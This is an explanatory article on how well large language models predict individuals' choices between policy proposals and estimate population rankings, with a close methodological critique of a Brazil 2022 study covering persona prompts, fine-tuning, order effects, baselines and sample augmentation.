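# How well large language models predict people's choices between policy proposals

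## How choices between policies are collected, added up and predicted

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue the text a user gives them. Researchers have begun to test whether LLMs can predict public opinion, including choices between policies. In tests of policy choices, people see two proposals and pick the one they prefer. A model then gets the same two proposals, usually with a few facts about the person, and picks one too. The researchers either count how often the model's pick matches the person's, or add up all the picks and check whether the model's picks rank the proposals in the same order as the people's.

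Predicting one person's choice and predicting the population's ranking are different tests. The first matters to anyone who wants software that could take part in a public consultation on that person's behalf, and the second matters to a government that wants to consult fewer people and still learn what everyone thinks. A method can do well on one test and badly on the other, but readers can easily mistake a good score on one for evidence of both.

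### Choosing between two proposals

The basic question in these experiments is the paired comparison, which shows a person two proposals and asks which one they prefer. A website that ran during Brazil's 2022 presidential election used 67 proposals from the candidates' programmes. Carefully ranking all 67 would be impractical, but almost anyone can say whether they would rather have more renewable energy or cheaper medicines. The proposals make 2,211 possible pairs (67 × 66 / 2), so each visitor answers a few dozen at most, and the researchers combine everyone's answers into a ranking.

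Salganik and Levy (2012) give the fullest case for the format in *Wiki surveys*. They built All Our Ideas, a free website on which anyone can run a survey made of paired comparisons. Respondents can answer as many or as few questions as they like, and every answer is usable, whereas a half-finished ordinary questionnaire is of little use. Respondents also have to set priorities, because they cannot declare every option equally important. The results are hard to rig because the site selects the pairs, so a campaigner may have to answer many questions before the favoured idea appears. The New York City Mayor's Office used the site in 2010 to gather ideas for a greener city. It started with 25 ideas of its own, and in about four months 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and added 464 ideas.

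Paired comparisons also have a drawback, because they reveal only relative preferences. Someone who likes both proposals and someone who detests both can give the same answer.

Navarrete, Macedo and colleagues built the Brazilian website and a French one with 120 proposals, which they describe in *Understanding Political Divisiveness using Online Participation data* (2022). They hid which candidate had made each proposal so that people would be less likely to judge the politician. All the participants were volunteers. They leaned left and were unusually well educated, and 72% of them in France and 61% in Brazil were men. Navarrete and colleagues say explicitly that the data describe these participants and not French or Brazilian voters. So when a study that uses such data reports that a model reproduced "the population's" preferences, that population is a few hundred or a few thousand volunteers.

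### From answers to a ranking

The simplest way to add up the answers is the win rate, the share of a proposal's paired comparisons in which people chose it:

W_i = (times people chose proposal i) / (times the platform showed proposal i)

A proposal's win rate ranges from 0, if it always loses, to 1, if it always wins. For example, a platform might have 24 answers on three proposals, in which A beats B 6–4, A beats C 3–1 and B beats C 7–3.

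| Proposal | Times chosen | Times shown | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 + 3 = 9 | 10 + 4 = 14 | 0.64 |
| B | 4 + 7 = 11 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 0.55 |
| C | 1 + 3 = 4 | 4 + 10 = 14 | 0.29 |

The win rate is related to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a proposal one point for every rival ranked below it. The two would rank proposals in the same order if every pair came up equally often. A win rate of 0.64 means that A won 64% of its contests against the particular rivals it faced, not that 64% of people support it. A mediocre proposal would do just as well on a platform full of unpopular ones.

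Within a platform, too, a policy's win rate depends on which rivals it meets. If B in the example met C ninety times instead of ten, with everything else the same and B still winning 70% of the time, B would have 4 + 63 = 67 wins from 100 showings. Its win rate of 0.67 would put it ahead of A, only because it met the weakest opponent more often. Nobody would have changed their mind, and A would still beat B when the two met.

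The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this. It gives each proposal i a positive strength score, s_i, and assumes that the chance of i beating j depends only on their two scores:

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

A proposal with a score of 3 should beat one with a score of 1 in three contests out of four. A computer finds the scores that make the observed answers most likely. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) describes a standard routine for doing this when ranking research proposals. The routine starts with equal scores. It then replaces each proposal's score s_i with its number of wins divided by the sum of n_ij / (s_i + s_j) over its opponents j, where n_ij is the number of times i and j met. It rescales the scores and repeats the process until they stop changing.

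With C's strength set to 1, the 24 answers above give scores of about 3.3 for A and 2.3 for B. These scores imply that A beats B 59% of the time, A beats C 77% and B beats C 69%, close to the observed 60%, 75% and 70%. Adding the eighty extra contests between B and C barely changes the scores (3.4, 2.3 and 1), and A still ranks first.

The model makes the strong assumption that one number is enough to describe each proposal. It cannot represent a cycle in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and it pools people who disagree. Salganik and Levy avoid the pooling by estimating how much each respondent values each item, using other respondents' answers to fill the gaps. An item's score is then its estimated chance, from 0 to 100, of beating a randomly chosen item for a randomly chosen respondent. If a platform picks pairs at random and shows each proposal hundreds of times, proposals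 should face opponents of roughly equal average strength, so the plain win rate is a reasonable summary.

### Getting a prediction out of a model

To predict a specific person's choice, researchers usually write a persona prompt, which describes the person and asks the model to answer as them. Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large Language Models (LLMs) as Agents for Augmented Democracy*, used the Brazilian data and asked the model to imagine being a Brazilian voter of a given sex, political leaning, education, age group and home city. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia (2026), in *Language models compress human preference geometry while political structure remains prompt-sensitive*, replayed choices from Chilean, French and Brazilian platforms with a shorter description that gave only age, sex and left–right self-placement (the number a person gives for their own position on a scale from left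 to right). Both descriptions leave out a lot, so two people who match on every listed trait can still disagree about pensions.

The temperature setting controls how random a model's answers are. At zero, the model gives its most likely answer, which makes an experiment easier to repeat. But it then predicts the same choice between two given policies for everyone with the same description.

Some researchers use an existing model without further training. Others fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the task, in this case choices that other participants made. This difference matters when comparing studies because fine-tuning gives a model information about local opinion that an untuned model lacks.

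LLMs also tend to favour an option because of its position. The usual check, called order reversal, is to ask the same question again with proposals A and B swapped. If the model then picks the other policy, the order determined its answer.

### Scoring the prediction

The main score for individuals is matched agreement, the share of choices in which the model picks the same proposal as the person it is predicting. If the model matches 12 of a person's 20 choices, matched agreement is 60%. A pick that differs from that person's counts as a miss, even if other people chose the same proposal from that pair.

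To test predictions for a population, researchers compute win rates twice, once from human choices and once from choices that include the model's predictions, and compare the two lists. Gudiño and colleagues do this with R², the square of the Pearson correlation. An R² of 1 means that the two lists fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, though their values may differ.

If we double the win rate of each of the three proposals above and subtract 0.5, we get predictions of 0.79, 0.60 and 0.07 (calculated from the unrounded rates), compared with true rates of 0.64, 0.55 and 0.29. These predictions are off by 14 percentage points on average, and they make a moderately unpopular proposal look like one that almost nobody wants. R² is still exactly 1, because the predicted and true rates lie on a straight line. Squaring the correlation also removes its sign, so a predictor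 that gave one minus each true win rate would get an R² of 1 even though it ranked the proposals in reverse order.

A rank correlation such as Kendall's tau detects the upside-down case. Tau is the number of pairs of proposals that the predicted and true rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the prediction is A, C, B and the truth is A, B, C, two pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is 1/3. A reversed ranking scores −1. The stretched win rates would still get a perfect 1, since their order is right. That is good enough for a city that wants to fund its residents' ten favourite projects, but a minister who wants to know how lopsided opinion is also needs accurate win rates.

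### What to compare the score with

A matched agreement of 60% is neither good nor bad until there is something to set beside it. The experiments use five yardsticks:

- A coin flip, which is right half the time on any choice between two options.
- The popularity baseline, which always picks the proposal that is more popular overall and knows nothing about the person.
- A demographic predictor, an ordinary statistical model that learns from other people's answers how age, sex, politics and so on go with particular choices.
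- A second person, meaning another participant's answer to the same question, which serves as the prediction.
- The reliability of the human data, or how well people's answers agree with their own answers on another occasion, and how well one group's ranking agrees with another's.

If 70% of people prefer A in a given pair, a coin flip predicts a person's choice correctly 50% of the time, and the popularity baseline, which predicts A for everyone, is right 70% of the time. A second person chosen at random matches the first 58% of the time, because both choose A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both choose B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A score of 65% on this pair would therefore be better than the coin flip and the second person but worse than the popularity baseline.

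*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 is better than another person's choice at predicting which of two life stories someone would choose. Beating a second person's choice is a real achievement for a program, but it does not by itself show that the program's predictions reflect anything specific to the individual.

The demographic predictor is a harder baseline for LLMs to beat, as *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) shows. In the study, four LLMs answered questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as if they were real respondents. The best of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 58.9% of answers exactly right, on questions that often have more than two options. A lookup table that returned the usual answer among people with similar demographics also got 58.9%,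 and a simple regression got 62.2%. On the World Values Survey, with respondents in 63 countries, the best LLM got 27.7% and the table got 38.8%.

The comparison gives the lookup table an advantage, because it learned from thousands of real answers to the same questions it had to predict, while the LLMs saw none of them. The popularity baseline has the same advantage, since finding out what is popular requires a survey. For a team with no survey data, an LLM may be the only one of these methods available. Still, the comparison shows that without such a baseline, an LLM's accuracy is not enough to show that the description of the person helped.

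Unlike the other yardsticks, reliability sets the best score a predictor could hope for. Navarrete and colleagues found that participants who saw a pair of proposals again put them in the same order 79.2% of the time in France and 89.2% in Brazil. The ceiling this sets on matched agreement depends on how the inconsistency is spread across pairs. If French participants are equally inconsistent on every pair, they give their usual answer about 88% of the time (0.88² + 0.12² ≈ 0.79), and a predictor that always gave their usual answer would score 88%. If they are certain about some pairs and choose at random on the rest, the ceiling is 79%. The same reasoning puts the Brazilian ceiling between 89% and 94%. These estimates assume that each repeat answer is independent of the last. People who remember their first answer will seem more consistent than they are, so the true ceilings may be lower.

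Sampling variation also limits how well a model can predict rankings, because the human ranking would shift a little with a new set of volunteers. Gudiño and colleagues drew two separate groups of 53 participants from their Brazilian data and compared the groups' win rates, which gave an R² of only about 0.72. The match improves with larger groups, and they estimate an R² of 0.95 for the full sample of 267 participants. No model could be expected to do much better than that against the same data.

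### Right about people, wrong about the population

The case in which 70% prefer A also shows the central difficulty of this research, which is that the best way to predict individual choices can give the wrong overall split. With no information about individuals, answering A every time is the most accurate strategy. It is right for 70% of people but overestimates support for A at 100%. A predictor that answers A for a random 70% of people and B for the rest gets the split exactly right, but it is right about individuals only 58% of the time, the same as using a random second person's choice. Tuning a model for matched agreement will therefore push it towards always answering A, while tuning it for correct shares will push it towards random answers in the right proportions.

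Knowing something about people reduces the conflict between predicting each person's choice and estimating overall support, but doesn't remove it. Suppose 60% of the population is on the left and 90% of them prefer A, while 40% is on the right and 40% of them prefer A. Overall support for A is still 70%. The best guess for each person is now A for the left and B for the right, which raises matched agreement to 78%, from 70% when guessing A for everyone. But these guesses put support for A at 60%, which is too low, whereas guessing A for everyone put it too high, at 100%. Answering at random with the correct odds for each group would restore the 70% estimate, but matched agreement would also fall back to 70%. Only a predictor that knew every person's answer could achieve both the highest matched agreement and the correct overall support.

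Rankings suffer less from this than shares do. In the earlier example with 24 answers about A, B and C, a predictor that picks the majority's favourite in every pair gets 16 of the 24 choices right and produces win rates of 1, 0.5 and 0. The order is correct and R² is 0.93, even though the predictor treats three contested questions as unanimous. A model can therefore have a high R² for a ranking while predicting no disagreement at all.

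Language models sometimes predict the same or nearly the same answer for everyone, even when people disagree. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave three models six facts about each of 340 American survey respondents and had them predict the respondents' attitudes to vaccines. In the survey, 70% agreed that vaccines are safe, but GPT-5.4-mini predicted that every respondent would agree. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) describes a model whose predictions for the 2024 US presidential vote were nearly the same for every respondent, whatever their demographics.

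Huang and Lee also found a case where predictions of individuals' answers improved while the predicted spread of answers became less accurate. They rewrote a casual prompt as a formal survey record and tested predictions of people's confidence in federal oversight of vaccine safety. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rewrite raised weighted kappa by 0.046 on average. Weighted kappa measures agreement with individuals' answers, allowing for chance and giving partial credit for near misses. But the predicted spread moved further from the real one, by 0.036 of a step on a three-point scale. For the other two models, the same rewrite brought the spread closer.

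The effect is small, and the gain in agreement may not mean that the predictions became more accurate. Kappa can rise when predictions become more spread out, even if the errors do not shrink, and in this average the squared error rose slightly. The version of the prompt that listed party last gives a clearer example, because Claude's typical error fell while the distribution got worse, but both changes narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests.

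*Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) reports a larger shift. On a question about immigration, giving the model a quarter of each person's profile instead of an eighth made its predictions for individuals more accurate. But it also made the model overpredict the answer "quite good" by 13 percentage points instead of 4, so the predicted distribution of answers was further from the real one. On a question about media use, a fuller profile made the predicted distribution more accurate and the predictions for individuals less accurate.

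A partial solution to this problem is to ask models for the probability of each possible answer instead of a single answer. When Chen and colleagues did this for the American survey, the predicted distributions came much closer to the real ones. The distance between them, on a scale where 0 means identical, fell from 0.056–0.090 to 0.011–0.023. Accuracy in predicting individuals' answers, taking the most likely answer as the model's guess, stayed about the same or rose slightly. The Brazilian experiment and the replay of Chilean, French and Brazilian choices instead had the model name a single proposal, A or B.

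## Brazil 2022: predicting one person's choices

Gudiño and colleagues ran their Brazilian experiment to test an idea called augmented democracy, in which each citizen would have a software agent that represents them on individual policies. In an ordinary election, voters must accept or reject each candidate's long list of proposals as a whole. This saves them a lot of work, but few people agree with everything on the list. An agent that could predict a citizen's view of each proposal might save the same work while letting them choose proposals separately. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), a doctoral thesis, reprints the study as its first chapter.

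Most of the models in the study date from 2023 and 2024 and are now far behind the best ones, so their accuracies are mainly of historical interest. The design still merits a detailed look because the same doubts about what an accuracy figure means apply to newer models.

### The volunteers, the proposals and the prompt

The data are 8,719 paired comparisons by 267 volunteers, about 33 each, from the Brazilian website, Brazucracia. Gudiño and colleagues describe the 67 proposals as coming from the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right, but their supplement also lists a third candidate, Ciro Gomes. In that list, 24 proposals were only Lula's, 21 were only Bolsonaro's, 15 appeared in both men's programmes and 7 were Gomes's.

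The persona prompt was a fill-in-the-blanks text. The study's example voter is a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree who lives in Rio de Janeiro and preferred curbing tax evasion to more privatisation. In slightly simplified English, with the blanks in italics, his prompt looked like this:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Context | Imagine that you are a Brazilian voter who is *male*, *liberal*, *college-educated* and *young* and lives in an *urban* area of *Rio de Janeiro (RJ)*. |
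| Question | Which of these two options would you choose? Name only A or B, without explaining. A: *actions to curb tax evasion*. B: *expand the privatisation of state-owned companies and infrastructure concessions*. |
| Answer | *A: actions to curb tax evasion* |

During training, the model saw the participant's real answer. During testing, it had to supply the answer itself.

The blanks contain less detail than the volunteers gave the website. The man's age becomes "young" and his master's degree becomes "college-educated". Political ideology has three possible values (liberal, centrist or conservative), and sex, age, education and type of area have two each. That makes 48 possible descriptions before adding the city and state.

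"Liberal" here means left-wing, as in American usage. Gudiño and colleagues also wrote a Portuguese version of the prompt, which uses the word for "leftist" instead. Switching language made little difference to their estimates of the overall ranking.

### Fine-tuning on half of the volunteers

Gudiño and colleagues randomly split the volunteers into two halves. They trained the models on one half's choices and tested them on the other's, roughly 4,360 choices each. The test therefore used new people but proposals that were also in the training data.

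The training data included each choice twice, with the options swapped the second time, so the right answer was A in one copy and B in the other. This meant a model could not improve its training score by favouring one letter.

For the fine-tuning itself they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a way of adjusting a model without rewriting all of it. A language model stores what it has learned in large tables of numbers, called weight matrices. Ordinary fine-tuning can change every number in every table, which takes a lot of memory. LoRA freezes the original table W and learns a correction to add to it:

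W′ = W + (α / r) × U × V

U is a tall, narrow table with r columns, and V is a short, wide one with r rows. Their product is the same size as W. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, but with r = 64, U and V together contain only 128,000. The constant α scales the correction.

Gudiño-Rosero reports settings of r = 64 and α = 16 for LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon, each trained on a single modest graphics processor. According to the study, about 12% of a model's parameters were retrained. OpenAI does not release the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so the researchers used the company's own service to fine-tune it.

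### How often the models matched people

The table shows matched agreement on the choices of the held-out volunteers. "7B" means that a model has about seven billion parameters.

| Fine-tuned model | Developer | Matched agreement |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | Meta | 76.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | 70.4% |
| Mistral 7B | Mistral | 69.4% |
| Falcon 7B | A research laboratory backed by Abu Dhabi's government | 69.3% |
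| BERT | Google | 50.8% |

Gudiño and colleagues also tested Meta's LLaMA-3 8B and Google's Gemma 7B, but they show those accuracies only on a chart, without the numbers. In the thesis, Gudiño-Rosero sums up the fine-tuned LLMs' accuracy as around 70–77%.

All these scores are well below the 89–94% ceiling suggested by how often Brazilian participants repeated their own answers. It's unclear why LLaMA-2 did so much better than the rest. It had the same training settings as Falcon, so the settings alone cannot explain the seven-point gap between the two.

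The published margins of error are too small to be useful for comparing the models. The study reports about ±0.14 percentage points, calculated by bootstrapping (recomputing the accuracy on 100 random resamples of the data). But with about 4,360 test choices and an accuracy of 70%, the usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 4,360), or about 1.4 percentage points, which is ten times as large. This formula also assumes that the choices are independent, but each volunteer made dozens of them.

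The published margin probably describes the average of the 100 resamples, which becomes more precise with each extra resample even though no new people are added. LLaMA-2's six-point lead over GPT-3.5 is probably too big to be due to chance, but the order of GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon could easily change with another set of volunteers.

The study included BERT, a much smaller model from 2018, to test whether a simpler model would be enough. BERT's accuracy was 50.8%, no better than a coin flip, but this is weak evidence against simple methods. BERT was trained on the same choices as the other models, and a baseline that used those choices to predict the more popular proposal would beat 50.8% unless the volunteers were split almost evenly on everything. So BERT probably failed to learn from this data, and its result doesn't show how well a simple method that did learn would have done.

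### Whose choices the models predicted better

All six LLMs were more accurate for liberals than for conservatives or centrists, and for college-educated volunteers than for the rest. Mistral, Falcon and Gemma were slightly more accurate for younger people, while the other three showed no clear age gap. LLaMA-2, Mistral and Falcon were more accurate for women, LLaMA-3 and Gemma were more accurate for men, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference between them.

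Unequal numbers in the fine-tuning data do not fully explain the political gap. Most of the volunteers were liberal, so the models had more liberal examples to learn from, but the gaps by ideology and education remained when Gudiño and colleagues retrained the models on balanced samples. If the training half had 70 people from one group and 30 from another, for example, they kept all 30 and drew 30 of the 70 at random.

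The cause could still be the models' original training text, which may contain more writing by people like the liberal, educated volunteers. But these volunteers may also agree with one another more than other volunteers do. If liberals typically split 80–20 on a pair of proposals and conservatives split 65–35, a model that always predicted each group's majority choice would be right 80% of the time for liberals and 65% for conservatives, even if it had no bias. The study doesn't report how much the members of each group agree with one another, so it can't separate these explanations.

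The p-values also look too low. Gudiño and colleagues report values below 0.01 for every gap by ideology and education, but the printed figures are consistent with a comparison between two sets of about 100 bootstrap runs. If that's how they ran the tests, the results have the same problem as the margins of error. All six models show these two gaps in the same direction, which is more persuasive, although they were all tested on the same volunteers.

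These gaps matter for an agent that acts on someone's behalf, whatever their cause, because it would represent conservatives and people without a degree less faithfully. Gudiño-Rosero concludes that the relevant question about such agents is who they are accurate for.

### Against the bundle rule

Gudiño and colleagues chose a political benchmark, the bundle rule, which predicts that a liberal will pick the proposal from Lula's programme and a conservative the one from Bolsonaro's. If people simply chose along party lines, the rule would be hard to beat, and agents that consider each proposal separately would be of little use.

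The rule makes no prediction for centrists. For everyone else, it makes one only when exactly one of the two proposals is in the favoured candidate's programme. Lula's programme contains 39 of the 67 proposals, including the shared ones, so for a liberal the rule covers 39 × 28 = 1,092 of the 2,211 possible pairs, or 49%. For a conservative it covers 50%.

On pairs that the rule can decide, the researchers compared the accuracy of six models with that of the rule for each of the four combinations of ideology (liberal or conservative) and candidate (Lula or Bolsonaro). The models were more accurate in 21 of the 24 comparisons. The exceptions were Mistral, Falcon and Gemma for liberals and Bolsonaro's proposals. For liberals and Lula's proposals, the rule scored 71%, every model scored at least 80%, and LLaMA-2 scored 15 points higher than the rule.

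It isn't entirely clear what these cells measure. The study defines them by the participant's choice, for example a liberal choosing one of Lula's proposals over one from another programme. Under that definition, the bundle rule would be right 100% of the time in that cell, since it always predicts that choice. The reported 71% makes more sense as the share of all such pairs in which liberals chose Lula's proposal. The 21 wins are also far from independent, because the six models were trained on data from the same people and given the same test.

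The other comparison used pairs in which both proposals come from the same candidate's programme, where the rule cannot decide between them. The models were right on 65–77% of these pairs, so they must have learned something beyond which candidate a proposal belongs to.

Gudiño and colleagues take the two results together as evidence that the models capture nuances in people's preferences beyond party lines. The results support this, but these nuances need not be specific to each person. Lula's programme included strengthening the national vaccination programme and a new fuel pricing policy. If most volunteers cared more about vaccines, a model could learn that from the training half and predict it for everyone in the test half, regardless of how each person was described.

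The bundle rule is also a weak baseline because it doesn't use the training data. It uses a person's ideology and the candidates' lists, whereas the models were given thousands of real choices between the same proposals they were later tested on.

### Answers that changed with the order

Before fine-tuning, the models always chose option A at temperature zero, whatever the proposals were, so Gudiño and colleagues report no results for them. Such a model would agree with people about half the time, because each person's preferred proposal is as likely to be option A as option B.

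Fine-tuning reduced the models' sensitivity to the order of the two proposals but did not eliminate it. Gudiño and colleagues measured a consistency rate, the share of pairs for which a model picks the same proposal in both orders. The rate was generally above 70% for GPT-3.5 and Falcon but not for the other models, even though their accuracy was similar or, in LLaMA-2's case, higher. So LLaMA-2's prediction changed with the order for roughly three pairs in ten.

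How the researchers scored those pairs affects what the 76.7% means, and neither the article nor its supplement explains it. Suppose that LLaMA-2 was consistent on exactly 70% of pairs:

- If inconsistent answers counted as wrong, accuracy could not have been higher than 70%. LLaMA-2 scored more than that, which rules this method out.
- If each order counted separately, every inconsistent pair gave one right answer and one wrong one. LLaMA-2 must then have been right on 88% of the consistent pairs, because 0.7 × 0.88 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.767. Scoring only one order, picked at random, would lead to about the same figure.
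- If the researchers left inconsistent pairs out, the 76.7% covers only the 70% of choices on which the model gave a stable answer. Settling the rest by coin flip would bring the overall accuracy down to about 69%.

Accuracy of 88% on the consistent pairs would be remarkable for a model that knows only a person's broad demographics, since people are not much more consistent than that. If the researchers left out the inconsistent pairs, the result is easier to believe, but LLaMA-2's lead over the other models might disappear. A lower consistency rate would strengthen both effects.

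An agent that votes on someone's behalf has to vote on the difficult pairs too, and its vote shouldn't depend on the order in which the options are listed. Gudiño and colleagues name order dependence among the reasons LLMs were not ready for use in a full augmented democracy system.

### The missing popularity baseline

The biggest gap in the evidence is that the study reports no popularity baseline, which is needed because of how the researchers split the data. A fine-tuned model could predict a new person's choice from the short description of that person and from other volunteers' choices involving the same proposals. Each proposal appeared in about 130 of the training comparisons (8,719 × 2 / 67 / 2), enough to estimate its win rate with a standard error of roughly four percentage points. A model could therefore score well by learning which proposals were popular and ignoring the description.

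The popularity baseline would match GPT-3.5, Mistral and Falcon if the average split between the two proposals were 70–30, and LLaMA-2 if it were 77–23. Splits that uneven are plausible in a group of mostly left-leaning, well-educated volunteers choosing between proposals as different as teachers' careers and green bonds.

Changing which traits the prompt included also made little difference to how well the models reproduced the population's overall ranking. This is only a hint about individual predictions, because traits can affect who prefers what without changing the totals much.

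The individual accuracies come from a test that neither kept proposals out of training nor put any of the test person's own choices into the prompt. With new proposals, counts of past wins would have been no help, and the models would have had to work from the text of the proposals. This is where a language model should have the greatest advantage over a table of win rates. The models could also have picked up each person's particular tastes if the prompt had included some of that person's choices.

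Computing the popularity baseline would have required no new data. Fuentes-Jofre and Candia measured one in their 2026 replay, which includes Brazilian choices, but they used untuned models. Their comparison therefore can't show how much of LLaMA-2's 76.7% came from information about the person.

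## Brazil 2022: estimating everyone's ranking from a small sample

In the other half of their study, Gudiño and colleagues tested whether a language model could help estimate the overall ranking of the 67 proposals from a small sample of people. They added the model's predicted choices to the real ones to form an augmented sample.

### How the experiment worked

The researchers treated the 267 Brazilian volunteers as the whole population and then acted as if they had heard from only some of them. They followed these steps:

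1. Draw 5%, 25% or 50% of the volunteers at random.
2. Fine-tune a model on those people's choices.
3. Take 20% of the remaining volunteers and have the model predict the choices they made, using their descriptions.
4. Calculate each proposal's win rate from the real and predicted choices together.
5. Calculate R² between these win rates and the win rates from all 267 people's real choices.

For comparison, they also calculated R² for the sample's real choices alone. The table shows roughly how much data each version used, assuming everyone made the average number of choices (about 33).

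| Share drawn | Real people | Times each proposal appears in their choices | Standard error of a win rate | People added by prediction | Predicted share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13 | 13 | 0.14 | 51 | 79% |
| 25% | 67 | 65 | 0.06 | 40 | 38% |
| 50% | 133 | 130 | 0.04 | 27 | 17% |
| 100% | 267 | 260 | 0.03 | 0 | 0% |

### Why 13 people give a noisy ranking

Thirteen people make about 430 choices between them. Each choice involves two of the 67 proposals, so each proposal appears only about 13 times. If the choices are independent, the standard error of a win rate W after n appearances is:

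SE = √(W × (1 − W) / n)

For a proposal that wins half of its contests, this gives a standard error of √(0.25 / 13), or about 0.14. Such a proposal could easily win only a quarter or as many as three quarters of its contests in the sample, and so rank near the bottom or the top by chance. With all 267 people, the standard error is about 0.03, which still leaves some doubt about the order of proposals with similar win rates.

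The formula ignores clustering, the tendency of choices by the same person to go together. Volunteers could leave the website at any time, so some answered many more questions than others, and one enthusiast could push the same proposal up or down several times. A small sample can also contain too many people from one political camp. On the Brazilian website, Navarrete and colleagues found that the proposal to expand privatisation won 12% of its contests among left-wing participants and 75% among right-wing ones. In a group of 13 left-wing and right-wing people, its expected win rate would be 22% with two right-wing members and 36% with five. Other right-wing proposals would rise too.

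### A large gain that fades

The 5% sample alone had an R² of about 0.30, and adding predicted choices raised it to about 0.75. With the 25% sample, the predictions added only 0.07–0.10. Gudiño and colleagues conclude that adding predictions is effective for samples smaller than about 30% of the population.

The fading is partly due to the design, because predictions make up 79% of the choices in the smallest augmented sample but only 17% in the largest. The more general reason is that the random error in real answers shrinks as more people answer, whereas a model's error is mostly systematic. If a model overrates one kind of voter's support for privatisation, it will probably do so for the next thousand voters of that kind too. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of such methods, also notes that generating more predictions reduces the randomness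 in a model's output but not the difference between the model and the public.

*What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (Bang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a model as worth r respondents if its predicted percentages are as accurate, on average, as the results of asking r randomly chosen people. Combining the model's predictions with the answers of n real respondents, correctly weighted, then gives an estimate worth n + r respondents. In the paper's tests on older surveys, a combination of language models turned 5 real respondents into the equivalent of 29, 20 into 43, and 100 into 123. The models added the equivalent of 23 or 24 respondents each time, which improves an estimate based on 5 people far more than one based on 100.

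The n + r rule doesn't apply exactly to the Brazilian experiment. It assumes that the model's errors are independent of the sample's, but Gudiño and colleagues trained each model on the same people whose answers it then supplemented. If those 13 people happened to like privatisation more than the other volunteers did, the model could learn this and repeat it in its predictions for the next 51.

Gudiño and colleagues also tried predicting whatever most of the models chose, but this did no better than the single models. A majority vote only helps if the models make different mistakes, and these had all learned from the same few people. Bang and colleagues found that combining models also helped little with newer models that didn't share such training. On older surveys, the best of their sixteen models was worth 23 respondents, and all sixteen together were worth 25.

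The prompt's language and which traits it included (political ideology, location, sex and education) made little difference either, which suggests that most of the gain came from the models' ability to predict which proposals are generally popular. That ability is useful for ranking proposals, and a consultation is easier to run when it needs fewer personal details.

### Adding people, choices or proposals

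Gudiño and colleagues distinguish several types of augmentation, according to what the model has to fill in.

| Type | Whose choices the model predicts | Which proposals they concern |
|---|---|---|
| I | New people's | The existing proposals |
| II A | The sampled people's | The existing proposals, in pairs they have not answered |
| II B | The sampled people's | New proposals |
| II C | The sampled people's | Both of the above |
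| III | New people's | New proposals |

The results so far are for Type I. The other types were tested with GPT-3.5, and Types II A and II B improved the estimates even more than Type I did. The researchers suggest this is because the model had more information about each person. For a new person it had only a demographic description, but for someone in the sample it also had some of that person's own choices. Two left-wing graduates from Recife might have identical descriptions in a prompt, but if one of them has already chosen tax cuts over public spending, that choice is evidence about their next answer.

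This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. The article doesn't specify whether the earlier choices appeared in the prompt or only in the training data, or how many choices the model added in each version. Thirteen people who answered 33 pairs each left more than 28,000 possible pairs unanswered, so predicting those could add far more data than predicting 51 new people's answers to about 1,660 pairs. A fair test would add the same number of predictions for the same people, with and without their earlier choices.

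Type II B matters most to a government that wants to test an idea it hasn't yet put to anyone. Gudiño and colleagues define it as covering proposals outside the original 67, but nobody had given real answers about any of those. They presumably hid some of the 67 during training and treated them as new, though they don't describe how.

### Training on choices or supplying the programme

Gudiño and colleagues also checked whether fine-tuning was necessary by comparing it with retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model relevant documents along with the question. They gave GPT-3.5 a summary of Lula's proposals when it was predicting a liberal's choice, and of Bolsonaro's when it was predicting a conservative's. Fine-tuning reproduced the population's preferences better, especially with the 25% and 50% samples.

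They take this as evidence that fine-tuning captures more than background knowledge about the candidates and can produce agents that represent individuals more accurately. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the second does not follow from a test of overall win rates, because a model can do better on that test without getting better at telling people apart.

The comparison also gave the two methods different information. In the larger samples, the fine-tuned model had learned from thousands of real choices, while the summary contained none at any sample size, so it's unsurprising that fine-tuning's advantage was clearest there. To test whether fine-tuning is the better method, the researchers would have needed to include the same sampled choices, or the win rates calculated from them, in the prompt.

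With newer models, that alternative can work well. Bang and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on weekly American polls, where its unaided predictions were worth 31 respondents. Adding the real results of three other questions from the same poll to the prompt raised this to 38.5, and adding half of the poll raised it to 50.5. The model was predicting overall percentages, so these results apply to estimating public opinion rather than predicting an individual's choices.

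### Is the improvement as large as it looks?

The R² of 0.75 doesn't measure the same thing as the reliability figures for the human data, which are 0.722 between two separate groups of 53 volunteers and 0.954 for the full sample. The researchers fitted a curve to the results for smaller groups, and the full-sample figure must be an extrapolation from it, because two separate groups of 267 would require 534 people.

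The reliability figures compare two groups with no members in common. In the augmentation test, the sample is part of the population it has to predict, so some answers appear on both sides of the comparison. This overlap has little effect when the sample is 13 people, but a large effect when it is half of the volunteers. Based on the 0.722 figure, two separate halves should have an R² of about 0.87 with each other, while either half should have an R² of about 0.97 with the whole group. An augmented sample can therefore score above 0.954 without being more reliable than the full data.

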